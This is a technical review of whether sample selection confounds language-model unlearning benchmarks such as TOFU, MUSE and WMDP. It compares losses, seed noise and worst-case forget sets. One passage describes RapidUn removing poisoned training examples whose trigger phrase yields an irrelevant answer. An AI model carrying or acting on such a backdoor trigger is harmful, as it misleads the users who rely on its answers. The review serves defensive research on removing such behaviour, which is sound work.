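# Sample-Level Difficulty in Language-Model Unlearning, and Whether Sample Selection Confounds Its Benchmarks

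## How unlearning is tested, and the assumption that all samples are equally hard

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. The motivation is partly legal. European privacy law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and newspapers and authors have sued over the use of their work. Unlearning could also make a model safer, for example by removing knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Deleting the source file is not enough, because a language model can memorize parts of its training text and reproduce them later.

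*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines unlearning in terms that most of the field shares. Given a model trained on some dataset, the forget set is the part of the dataset that the model should forget, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained model is trained on the retain set alone, and an unlearning method succeeds if it produces a model that behaves like the retrained one. A sample is a single unit of the forget set, whether a sentence, a question with its answer or a whole document.

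Training is partly random, so retraining twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as producing the same probability distribution over model weights as retraining does. Matching a retrained model's answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet that definition. The unlearning methods used on large language models are approximate, and tests can only estimate how close they come to exact unlearning.

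Retraining a model without the data to be deleted would remove that data's influence, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. An older technique splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. This has to be set up before training starts, so it can't be used on a finished model. Requests also arrive one at a time. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, point out that European law allows 30 days for each, so a developer cannot save up a year of requests and retrain once.

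### The common losses

Most unlearning methods briefly fine-tune the trained model on a special loss. In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the current model's probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the model before unlearning, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

Gradient ascent, which Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought to language models, runs ordinary training in reverse and pushes down the probability of the text to forget:

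$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

This loss has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple classifier, a sample's gradient does not shrink even after the model has stopped predicting that sample. In their experiments on language models, utility soon dropped to zero and the output became gibberish.

GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place, with $\lambda$ setting the balance:

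$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, treats each forget sample as an answer the model should disprefer, and eases off as the sample's probability falls below its starting value:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F[\log(1 + r^\beta)]$$

Here $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each sample, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in MUSE, it is still about 0.67 when an answer has fallen to a thousandth of its original probability, and about 0.02 when it has fallen by a factor of $10^{20}$. (The probability of a whole answer is a product over all its tokens,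 so drops of that size are not exotic.)

SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and corrects for the length of the answer, $|y|$. In place of $r$ it uses $p = \pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$, the (geometric) average probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F[\log(1 + e^{\gamma} p^\beta)]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is normally zero. In practice users of NPO and SimNPO usually add the same retain term as in GradDiff.

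These losses weight the samples in a forget set differently. Gradient ascent gives each sample the same weight throughout, while NPO sets the weight by how far the sample's likelihood under the model has moved from its starting value. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, designed SimNPO because they thought this was a poor basis for weighting. A sample that the original model barely remembered may already be about as likely as it would be under a retrained model, yet NPO keeps lowering its likelihood and does too little to unlearn strongly memorized samples. If they are right, the mix of samples in a forget set could favour one loss over another.

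The mixed results for SimNPO show how hard it is to say which unlearning method is best. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) ranked it first of eight methods but cautioned that the ranking procedure has limits. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that, with nothing in SimNPO to tie the unlearned model to the original, the model often drifts away from it and loses much of its utility, even with a retain term.

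### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP contain

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Since the authors do not exist, a model can only learn about them from fine-tuning on these 4,000 pairs. The benchmark has three fixed splits, in which the model must unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Fine-tuning another copy of the base model on the remaining authors takes little compute, and that copy serves as the retrained model.

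The test returns to the questions in the forget set. For each question $q$, TOFU computes a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean over five wrong answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained one. Its p-value is TOFU's forgetting score, under the name "forget quality": a high value means that the test cannot tell the two models apart. Utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, from three metrics on each of three sets of questions: the retained authors, real authors and general world facts.

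MUSE uses real text. Its News part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, which Lee and colleagues divided at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set, and a holdout set that the model never trains on. In the Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set comes from a fan wiki about it. Again, a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone stands in for the retrained model. One test gives the model the opening of a passage and scores how closely it reproduces the continuation. Another asks it questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts of the text. A third, a membership inference attack, tries to tell from the model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. MUSE also measures utility on the retain set and how well unlearning methods handle larger forget sets and several requests in a row.

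WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, separates training material from test material. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected some 4,000 four-choice questions from experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The forget set contains biology papers from PubMed and passages from GitHub, and the retain set contains general text from Wikipedia. The unlearning method never trains on the questions, because the goal is to remove a whole field of knowledge by training on a limited sample of it. The training and test material are still closely related, since the biology papers are sources for the biosecurity questions. The paper's unlearning method, which disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text, cut the biosecurity accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge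 test, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

This difference in design limits what each benchmark can reveal about single samples. In TOFU, a training item and a test item concern the same fact, so a researcher can check how well the model forgot a particular question. In WMDP, a paper in the forget corpus may bear on several questions or on none, and the score covers the whole field. WMDP also has no retrained model for comparison, because it starts from ordinary released models such as Zephyr, and nobody is going to repeat their pretraining without the biology data. MUSE lies between the two because its questions are derived from the text the model should forget but are not part of that text.

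All three remain in use in 2026. Dorna and colleagues described them in 2025 as the most cited and used benchmarks and put them into one software framework. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, written for a February 2027 conference, Fan, Wang and colleagues call WMDP the most popular choice. Of the twelve methods in their table, seven have results on WMDP, four on TOFU and three on MUSE. They also prefer WMDP, partly because TOFU and MUSE require fine-tuning the model before unlearning, which reduces its ability to follow instructions and makes later measurements of utility harder to interpret. A new method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP's combination of hazardous corpora, Wikipedia text and multiple-choice questions. TOFU has a stronger claim to be the standard benchmark for removing particular data rather than a capability.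 *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models.

### Where the assumption of equal difficulty comes from

The way people test unlearning assumes that all samples are equally hard to forget, though hardly anyone has argued that they are. In *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that most studies draw the forget set at random from the training data and report a method's performance on it, as though any other draw would have served as well.

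Convenience explains much of this. Jang and colleagues drew their samples at random from 15,000 passages of 200 tokens each. They reported the average of five draws, with the individual runs in an appendix and no standard deviation. The pool came from a public challenge on extracting training text, whose passages were already known to be fairly easy to extract, so it was not a random sample of the training data. The same paper reports that the kind of text (code, licences, encyclopedia articles) plays a critical part in how hard it is to forget. Evidence against equal difficulty has therefore existed since gradient ascent was first used for unlearning in language models, but researchers kept averaging across samples.

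There is also a good reason for random division in MUSE. The membership inference attack there compares the forget set with the holdout set, and the comparison is valid only if the two sets are similar apart from whether the model was trained on them. If the forget set were full of unusual articles, the attack's results would differ between the two sets even for a model trained on neither.

TOFU's fixed splits help reproducibility because every paper can use the same authors. Maini and colleagues grade the severity of their task only by how many authors must be forgotten, regardless of which ones.

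Someone who knows nothing about future deletion requests may reasonably model them as a random draw from the training data. Maini and colleagues instead expected requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents, such as a private individual mentioned in one Wikipedia article. TOFU imitates this by giving every author 20 question-answer pairs and the same number of passes in fine-tuning. This evens out exposure, which is one plausible source of difficulty, but answers can still vary in length and in how easily a model could guess them.

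Finally, a single average is easy to report in a table, but it can hide differences between samples. MUSE's scores for verbatim text and for knowledge are both means over the forget set. A mean of 30 out of 100 could come from a model that scores 30 on every question, or from one that scores 100 on three questions in ten and 0 on the rest. In the second case, unlearning has failed for the people whose data those three questions test. TOFU's statistical test keeps more detail because it compares whole distributions, but it also produces only one number per forget set.

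If unlearning requests arrived at random, the mean over many random forget sets would be the right figure to report. But a single small draw is a poor estimate of that mean, and real requests may not be random.

### Four meanings of difficulty

To say that one sample is harder than another requires a measure, and the literature has at least four. They need not agree.

One way to define difficulty is that a sample is harder if the model needs more updates, or larger ones, to reach a threshold for forgetting it. Jang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten when the model does no better on it than on text it never saw, both in reproducing its continuation and in predicting its tokens one by one. Feng and colleagues start from this idea of difficulty and measure it as the squared distance between the model's weights before and after unlearning.

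Another measure of difficulty is how much knowledge remains after a fixed amount of training. Maini and colleagues ran each method for five epochs, or five passes over the forget set. By this measure, whatever the model can still answer afterward was hard to remove.

Choosing between these two senses of difficulty means choosing a stopping rule. A study that stops at a threshold makes the leftover knowledge roughly equal for all samples, so any difference in difficulty has to appear elsewhere, often in the damage to utility. In this third sense, a sample is hard if forgetting it makes the model lose a lot of what it should keep. Feng and colleagues connect this damage to the work required, arguing that larger updates disturb more of the model. That is plausible, but forgetting a sample could also take few updates and still do harm if its content is closely tied to the retain set.

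The last measure is distance from the retrained model, which can lead to the opposite conclusion from a leftover-knowledge score. On MUSE News, the retrained model still scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never saw, because the metric counts overlapping words. Gradient ascent lowers the score to 0.0, which is a perfect leftover-knowledge score but a large overshoot relative to the retrained model. Its utility on the retain set is also 0.0.

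Fan, Liu and colleagues use this last meaning to compare samples within TOFU's 5% forget set. After NPO, forget quality was 0.58 on the half with the shortest answers and 0.81 on the half with the longest. They take this as a sign that short answers are harder to unlearn. The evidence is thin because both scores are p-values far above 0.05, which means the test detects no difference from the retrained model in either half. Their comparison by memorization is stronger, because forget quality after NPO could drop to nearly zero on samples that the original model had memorized strongly.

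### Confounding, and three separate claims

Two causes are confounded when they vary together, so that an observed result could come from either. Suppose a magazine tests one stain remover on coffee and another on red wine, and the first does better. The first product may be better, or coffee may be easier to wash out. Testing both products on coffee removes the confounding, but the product that does better on coffee could still do worse on wine.

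Unlearning has both problems. Feng and colleagues warn that an algorithm may look superior only because its samples were easy to forget, and they report that scores change when they redraw the forget set. As stated, the warning applies to comparisons between papers that used different forget sets. A single paper usually tests all methods on the same samples, but its result might not hold for other samples.

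An invented example shows how the two come apart. The figures are percentages of knowledge left after unlearning, so lower is better.

| Method | Easy sample | Hard sample | Average, 20% hard | Average, 50% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 24 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 70 | 30 | 45 |

The hard sample is harder for all three methods, so samples differ in difficulty. A and C both do 15 points worse on the harder forget set than on the easier one, and A stays 10 points ahead of C. This is a level shift, because the scores change but the order of the two methods does not. A and B show a ranking change, since A does better on the easier set and B does better on the harder one. Their order switches when a third of the samples are hard.

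A level shift is enough to invalidate a comparison between A's score in one paper and C's in another, but it doesn't affect a comparison of the two methods on the same forget set. Only a ranking change threatens a shared benchmark's conclusion about which method is better. For the ranking to change, samples must vary in difficulty and the methods must respond differently to that variation, as A and B do here.

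The claims therefore need different evidence. Per-sample scores from one method can show that samples differ in difficulty. Showing that the choice of samples shifts a method's score requires several forget sets of the same size, because size also affects the score. Showing that the choice changes how methods rank requires running at least two methods on each of several forget sets, and the reversal must be larger than a new random seed would produce on the same samples.

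## Redrawing the forget set at random

The most direct way to test whether the choice of samples matters is to draw new ones and rerun the experiment. Feng and colleagues did this with GradDiff and NPO to motivate their paper. They randomly drew either a single sample or a group from standard benchmark datasets, then ran each method until the model's memorization accuracy on those samples fell below a fixed threshold. Memorization accuracy is the share of a text's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. They repeated the experiments five times.

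NPO and GradDiff stop at the same threshold, so the comparison is mainly about how well the model performs afterward. Performance varied with the samples even under a single method, which suggests that the choice of samples can raise or lower a method's scores. NPO beat GradDiff on most samples but lost to it on some, which suggests that the choice can also change which method ranks higher. However, the paper shows both results in a figure, with no table of scores and no significance test.

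The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is unclear from the description whether the five repeats were five new draws or five reruns on each draw. If NPO were better on every sample by one standard deviation of the run-to-run noise in the gap between the methods, GradDiff would still win 16% of single runs and would have a 58% chance of winning at least one run in five. If each sample's score were instead the mean of five reruns, noise would reverse the order on only about 1% of samples.

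The two methods also perform similarly, which makes reversals more likely. In the paper's main results on TOFU's 10% split, the model got 84.8% of the forget questions wrong after GradDiff and 83.5% after NPO. NPO had better utility (0.773 against 0.727), so the ranking on the full split already depends on the measure.

### Three hundred composite samples

The second experiment tests whether some samples are harder to unlearn than others. Forgetting one question barely changes a model's weights, so Feng and colleagues drew 40 question-answer pairs at random from the TOFU forget set, with replacement, and joined them into one composite sample. They made 300 of these composites and unlearned them with gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO, stopping early once the material counted as forgotten. The average absolute change in the weights varied considerably between composites under all three methods,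 and they concluded that samples differ in difficulty.

Joining 40 pairs into each composite should have hidden most of the differences in difficulty between pairs. The forget set has 400 pairs about 20 authors, so a typical composite holds about 38 distinct pairs and covers 17 of the authors. If difficulty is additive, the average difficulty of a composite varies only about 16% as much as that of a single pair ($1/\sqrt{40}$). Visible differences between composites would then imply large differences between pairs, provided that the samples caused them. Randomness in the unlearning run would also scatter the results, and joining pairs does not average that out.

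Weight change is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The stopping rule compares each composite with the average memorization of all samples in the initial model, so a composite that starts far above that average can need a larger weight change even if it loses memorization just as quickly. AdamW, the optimizer used here, rescales its updates so that the size of each step depends mostly on the learning rate and little on the size of the gradient. The total change therefore depends heavily on the number of steps, which fits the idea of difficulty as work. But weight change doesn't measure collateral damage, since a small change to weights that many facts depend on could do more harm than a large change elsewhere.

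A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the samples themselves matter. To check their MRD score (discussed in a later section), Feng and colleagues took ten random samples for each of TOFU and WMDP and counted the updates needed to forget each one, repeating this three times. The order of difficulty was roughly the same across methods, which noise alone would not produce. But if the same samples are hard for every method, redrawing the forget set is more likely to move all the methods' scores up or down together than to change their ranking.

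### How much of the variation is seed noise

A training seed fixes the random choices in training the original model, and an unlearning seed fixes those in the unlearning run. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the scores change when only the seeds change. Most of the work is on image classifiers, with 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each training seed. For most methods, the training seed affected the scores more than the unlearning seed did.

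They also ran a small test on TOFU, training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with five seeds and making every copy forget the same two authors. Under some methods, including gradient ascent, the results covered nearly the full range of possible scores for both forget quality and utility. Scores can therefore vary widely even when the samples stay the same. Feng and colleagues describe no control runs that keep the sample fixed and change only the seed, so seed noise could account for some of the spread and reversals in their results.

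For an average over $I$ training seeds, with $J$ unlearning seeds for each, Lanyon and colleagues give the variance as

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Rerunning the unlearning many times from one trained model shrinks only the second term. The same reasoning extends to the forget set. If an experimenter runs each of $K$ random forget sets with each of $I$ seeds, the variance of the overall average is

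$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{set}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{KI}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ covers the remaining noise and any tendency of particular seeds to do badly on particular sets. A redraw with a new seed each time mixes all three terms. Separating them requires crossing several sets with several seeds.

Redrawing the forget set takes less compute than it might seem. The original model learns the whole dataset regardless of which samples it must later forget, so one trained copy can serve every draw, and Lanyon and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to train each copy. Scores such as forget quality take more compute because each draw needs its own retrained model.

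### How far averaging helps

A single sample can be unusually easy or hard, but a benchmark averages over many. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error of the average, meaning its typical distance from the average over the whole pool, is then the standard deviation of the per-question scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. For example, if scores on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error with 400 independent questions is $0.3/20 = 0.015$. By this calculation, reversals on single samples are weak evidence about the results of a 400-sample benchmark.

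TOFU's questions are not independent, however. They come in groups of 20 about the same author, and an author who is hard to forget may be hard to forget on all 20. If the scores of two questions about the same author have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

$$1 + (20 - 1)\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, again only an illustration, the factor is 6.7. The 400 questions then carry as much information as about 60 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.039. The smaller splits fare worse:

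| TOFU split | Authors | Questions | Standard error if questions are independent | Standard error if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 0.047 | 0.123 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

Writing more questions about the same 20 authors would hardly improve the benchmark's precision. Even with an unlimited number of questions, the standard error would stay at about 0.037, so greater precision requires more authors.

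A correlation of 0.3 looks reasonable compared with those in other tests of language models, although these tests don't involve unlearning. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real tests. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions share a passage, 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Given the cluster sizes, these ratios imply correlations of very roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

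The error in a comparison depends on whether both methods were tested on the same authors. If two papers test the same method on different random sets of 20 authors, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 0.055 ($\sqrt{2} \times 0.039$) from the draw alone. When two methods run on the same authors, their shared difficulty cancels out, which is why Miller recommends analysing the difference question by question. If the two methods' errors from the draw have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.017; at a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.039. The gap between GradDiff and NPO on forget questions is about one percentage point, smaller than both of these standard errors, so another draw of authors might well reverse it.

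The calculation leaves out seed noise. One unlearned model answers all 400 questions, so an unlucky seed can shift all the answers together. The calculation also doesn't apply to TOFU's forget quality, which is not an average over questions.

### Papers that change only the seed

Papers from 2025 and 2026 that check the stability of their results often change only the seed. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports small standard deviations across three unlearning seeds on TOFU (for instance, 0.794 ± 0.008 for text overlap on retained authors) and concludes that the behaviour is "a property of the method". All three runs use the same forget set, so they cannot show whether the result would hold for other authors. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that an addition to SimNPO raises the overall score by 0.100 ± 0.003 across three seeds.

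These standard deviations are much smaller than the swings that Lanyon and colleagues saw under gradient ascent, so some methods may be more stable. They are also well below the illustrative 0.039. If that figure is roughly right, a new set of authors would change such scores several times as much as a new seed does.

Other papers report no reruns. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) gives a single TOFU run on the standard 20 authors and takes its baseline numbers from an earlier paper. Reusing those numbers is legitimate because both papers use the same authors, but for the same reason the comparison can't reveal an effect of the draw. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) also uses one seed. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the test targets after the run and explicitly does not present this as variation across seeds. This resampling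 can estimate the sampling error calculated above, but the model never unlearns a different forget set.

### Papers that redraw the forget set

Two studies outside language models redraw the forget set. *SUPREME* (2026) reports ten seeds for image classifiers, and in the worst cases the forgetting score had a standard deviation of 34 to 38 percentage points. As the paper acknowledges, each seed changed the initial weights, the data order, the forget set and the randomness of the unlearning method together, so the results don't show how much the draw contributed. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) separate the forget-set draw from the training seed. In their main experiments, all ten training seeds share one forget set for each dataset and size, and a separate check tests whether the results are robust to how the forget set is sampled. However, their main models are small networks trained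 on tabular data, which are very different from language models.

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew five random subsets of each size from the WMDP forget data and always tested the model on the same questions. It compared NPO with RMU, the method from the WMDP paper that disturbs the model's activations. The scores below are the percentage of hazardous questions the model got wrong after unlearning on 5% of the data, with standard deviations over the five draws. Random guessing would score 75%.

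| Subject | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 72.0 ± 1.8 | 72.5 ± 1.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 73.3 ± 0.8 | 67.2 ± 4.2 |

In biology the gap is smaller than either spread, so a single draw could easily put either method first. In cybersecurity RMU's lead is larger than the spread, and NPO's score varied about five times as much as RMU's, which suggests the two methods respond differently to the choice of documents. But five draws give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the figures don't separate the effect of the draw from other randomness in the runs.

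This kind of redraw changes what the model trains on during unlearning but not the test questions. Stable scores may only mean that the documents are interchangeable. Pal and colleagues suspect this, attributing the success of small subsets to correlations among the documents, and they expect it might diminish if the documents were independent. The author biographies in TOFU are separate, so stable scores on WMDP don't guarantee stable scores on TOFU.

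*RapidUn* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a ranking survives new draws. The task is to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget poisoned training examples, in which a trigger phrase leads to an irrelevant science-fiction answer. Each of three seeds brings a new forget set and retain set and a new training run, but all methods share the same draw. The scores are the share of trigger prompts that still produce a bad answer, so lower is better:

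| Samples to forget | Gradient ascent | LoReUn | RapidUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.01 |
| 80 | 0.19 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |

LoReUn is an earlier method that weights samples by their loss. The methods rank in the same order on average at every size, and the spread shrinks by a factor of three or four between 10 and 80 samples. Averaging over independent samples would shrink it by a factor of 2.8, which is close enough given only three draws. With ten samples, LoReUn's standard deviation is larger than its distance from RapidUn, so the order may have switched in an individual draw, though the averages can't show whether it did. The poisoned examples are artificial and similar to each other, which probably makes the ranking steadier than it would be for a mixed set of facts.

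One TOFU experiment separates the effect of the draw from training randomness, but it ranks sets of languages rather than unlearning methods. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) studies which languages to use for unlearning so that a fact disappears in other languages too. It compares the rankings of language sets on two forget sets with no samples in common, and repeats each ranking with five orders of the training data. Rank correlations between the two forget sets ranged from 0.67 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Between training orders on a single forget set, the typical correlation was 0.76 to 0.84. The rankings were mostly similar on both forget sets, but in the weakest case, with a Qwen model, only one language set appeared in the top five both times.

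## Forget sets chosen on purpose to be easy or hard

Randomly redrawing the forget set shows how much a score varies among ordinary forget sets, but it almost never produces an extreme one. In 2024 researchers began choosing the samples deliberately to see how much a forget set's composition can change the results. They started with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times, so the researchers could compare each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set.

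### The search for a worst-case forget set

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, looked for the forget set whose influence is hardest to erase. (Some of them went on to design SimNPO.) Nobody can try every possible set, so they wrote the search as a two-level optimization, in which one problem contains another. Each training sample $z_i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the sample is in the forget set and 0 otherwise. The inner level unlearns the current candidate set:

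$$\theta_u(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \left[(1-w_i)\,\ell(\theta; z_i) - w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, so the inner level works much as GradDiff does. The outer level picks the $m$ samples that make up the forget set:

$$\min_w \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i w_i = m$$

A low loss means that the unlearned model still predicts the sample well, so the outer level favours samples that the model has not forgotten. The small $\gamma$ term keeps the search stable.

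During the search, each sample's weight can take any value between 0 and 1, and the $m$ samples with the largest weights form the final set. The search is difficult because changing the weights changes the whole unlearned model. Fan and colleagues simplify it with an inner optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of the unlearned model with respect to the weights is zero. The gradient for each sample's weight is then the sample's loss after unlearning plus $2\gamma w_i$. Each outer step therefore shifts weight from samples with a high loss to samples with a low one. This method ignores how the new weights will affect the next round of unlearning, so the search can find a very hard set without finding the hardest.

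The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The retrained model misclassified 5.3% of the forget set when that set was a random 10% of the training data, and 0.0% when it was the worst-case set of the same size. A membership inference attack classified 12.9% of the random set and 0.0% of the worst-case set as images the retrained model had never trained on. Accuracy on new test images was nearly the same (94.4% and 94.7%). Results were similar for sets of 1%, 5% and 20%.

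The name "worst-case" is confusing because these numbers come from a model that never saw the forget set. The retrained model classifies all these images correctly because it learns the same thing from the remaining data. Other results in the paper fit this reading. On CIFAR-100, a network trained without the worst-case 5% or 10% of the data was more accurate than one trained on all of it. In a set of celebrity portraits where most blond people are women, the search picked many blond women.

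The set is therefore hard only in the sense that knowledge remains after unlearning. It is easy when measured by distance from the retrained model, because the original model already behaves like the retrained one.

### How the methods changed places

Fan and colleagues ran nine approximate methods on both kinds of set. They also reversed the outer objective to find an "easiest" set, where the retrained model misclassified 43% of the images. The table gives the distance from the retrained model in percentage points (lower is better), averaged over four measures: accuracy on the forget set, accuracy on the retain set, accuracy on test images, and the result of the membership attack.

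| Method | Random set | "Worst-case" set | "Easiest" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.0 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty that shrinks weights | 2.3 | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 4.4 | 0.1 | 27.2 |
| Random relabelling | 4.4 | 24.9 | 11.4 |
| SalUn | 1.9 | 24.5 | 11.9 |

Random relabelling trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, does the same but updates only the weights that matter most for those samples.

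SalUn ranks first of the nine methods on random sets, though by a negligible margin, and sixth on the worst-case set. The drop comes almost entirely from the membership attack, which classified 96% of the worst-case images as unseen. The model still labelled 99% of them correctly after SalUn, so the method had mostly changed how the model responds to these images without changing its predicted class. Fine-tuning only the last layer shows the opposite pattern because it barely forgets anything, which is right for the worst-case set but a serious failure on the "easiest" one.

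The reversal is clearer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On random sets, random relabelling comes closer to the retrained model than fine-tuning does (9.2 points away against 15.8), but on the worst-case set it is much further away (23.0 against 2.5). The underlying scores all have standard deviations below two points, so seed noise can't explain the switch. In image classifiers, the choice of samples can therefore change which method performs better.

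Worst-case sets of images selected with one architecture were also worst-case for the other three that the team tried, which suggests that the effect comes largely from the data.

Fan and colleagues left language models as an open question. Their closest experiment to one on language models used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. After unlearning a worst-case tenth of 100 prompts, the model could still generate images of what those prompts described, but the paper shows this only with sample pictures. A later section covers the CUD score for language models, which builds on the same kind of two-level search. In text, the closest counterpart to a worst-case image would probably be a fact that the retain set repeats or implies.

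### Sorting samples by memorization and entanglement

A search finds a hard set without explaining why it is hard. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, instead sorted samples by two properties that they expected to matter. The first is memorization. For a training procedure $A$ and a dataset $D$, the memorization score of sample $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

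This score is the chance that a model labels the sample correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the chance after training on the same dataset without that sample. A typical picture scores near 0 because the model gets it right either way, while a mislabelled or very odd picture can score near 1.

The second property is entanglement, which belongs to the forget set as a whole. Let $\phi_i$ be the embedding of sample $i$, the list of numbers that represents it just before the network's last layer. With $\mu_R$, $\mu_F$ and $\mu$ as the mean embeddings of the retain set, the forget set and all the data, the entanglement score is

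$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}(\phi_i-\mu_R)^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}(\phi_j-\mu_F)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_R-\mu)^2+(\mu_F-\mu)^2\right]}$$

The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far the two sets' centres are from the overall centre. A high score means the sets overlap.

For memorization, Zhao and colleagues formed three forget sets: the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 nearest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. For entanglement, they ranked images by distance from the overall centre. The farthest 3,000 formed the low-entanglement set, and progressively closer images formed the medium and high sets. They scored each method by multiplying three terms, one for each of the forget set, the retain set and the test images. Each term is 1 minus the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained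 models, so a perfect score is 1.

| Method | CIFAR-10, low memorization | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| SCRUB | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
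| Random relabelling | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

NegGrad+ is the counterpart of GradDiff for image models. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set.

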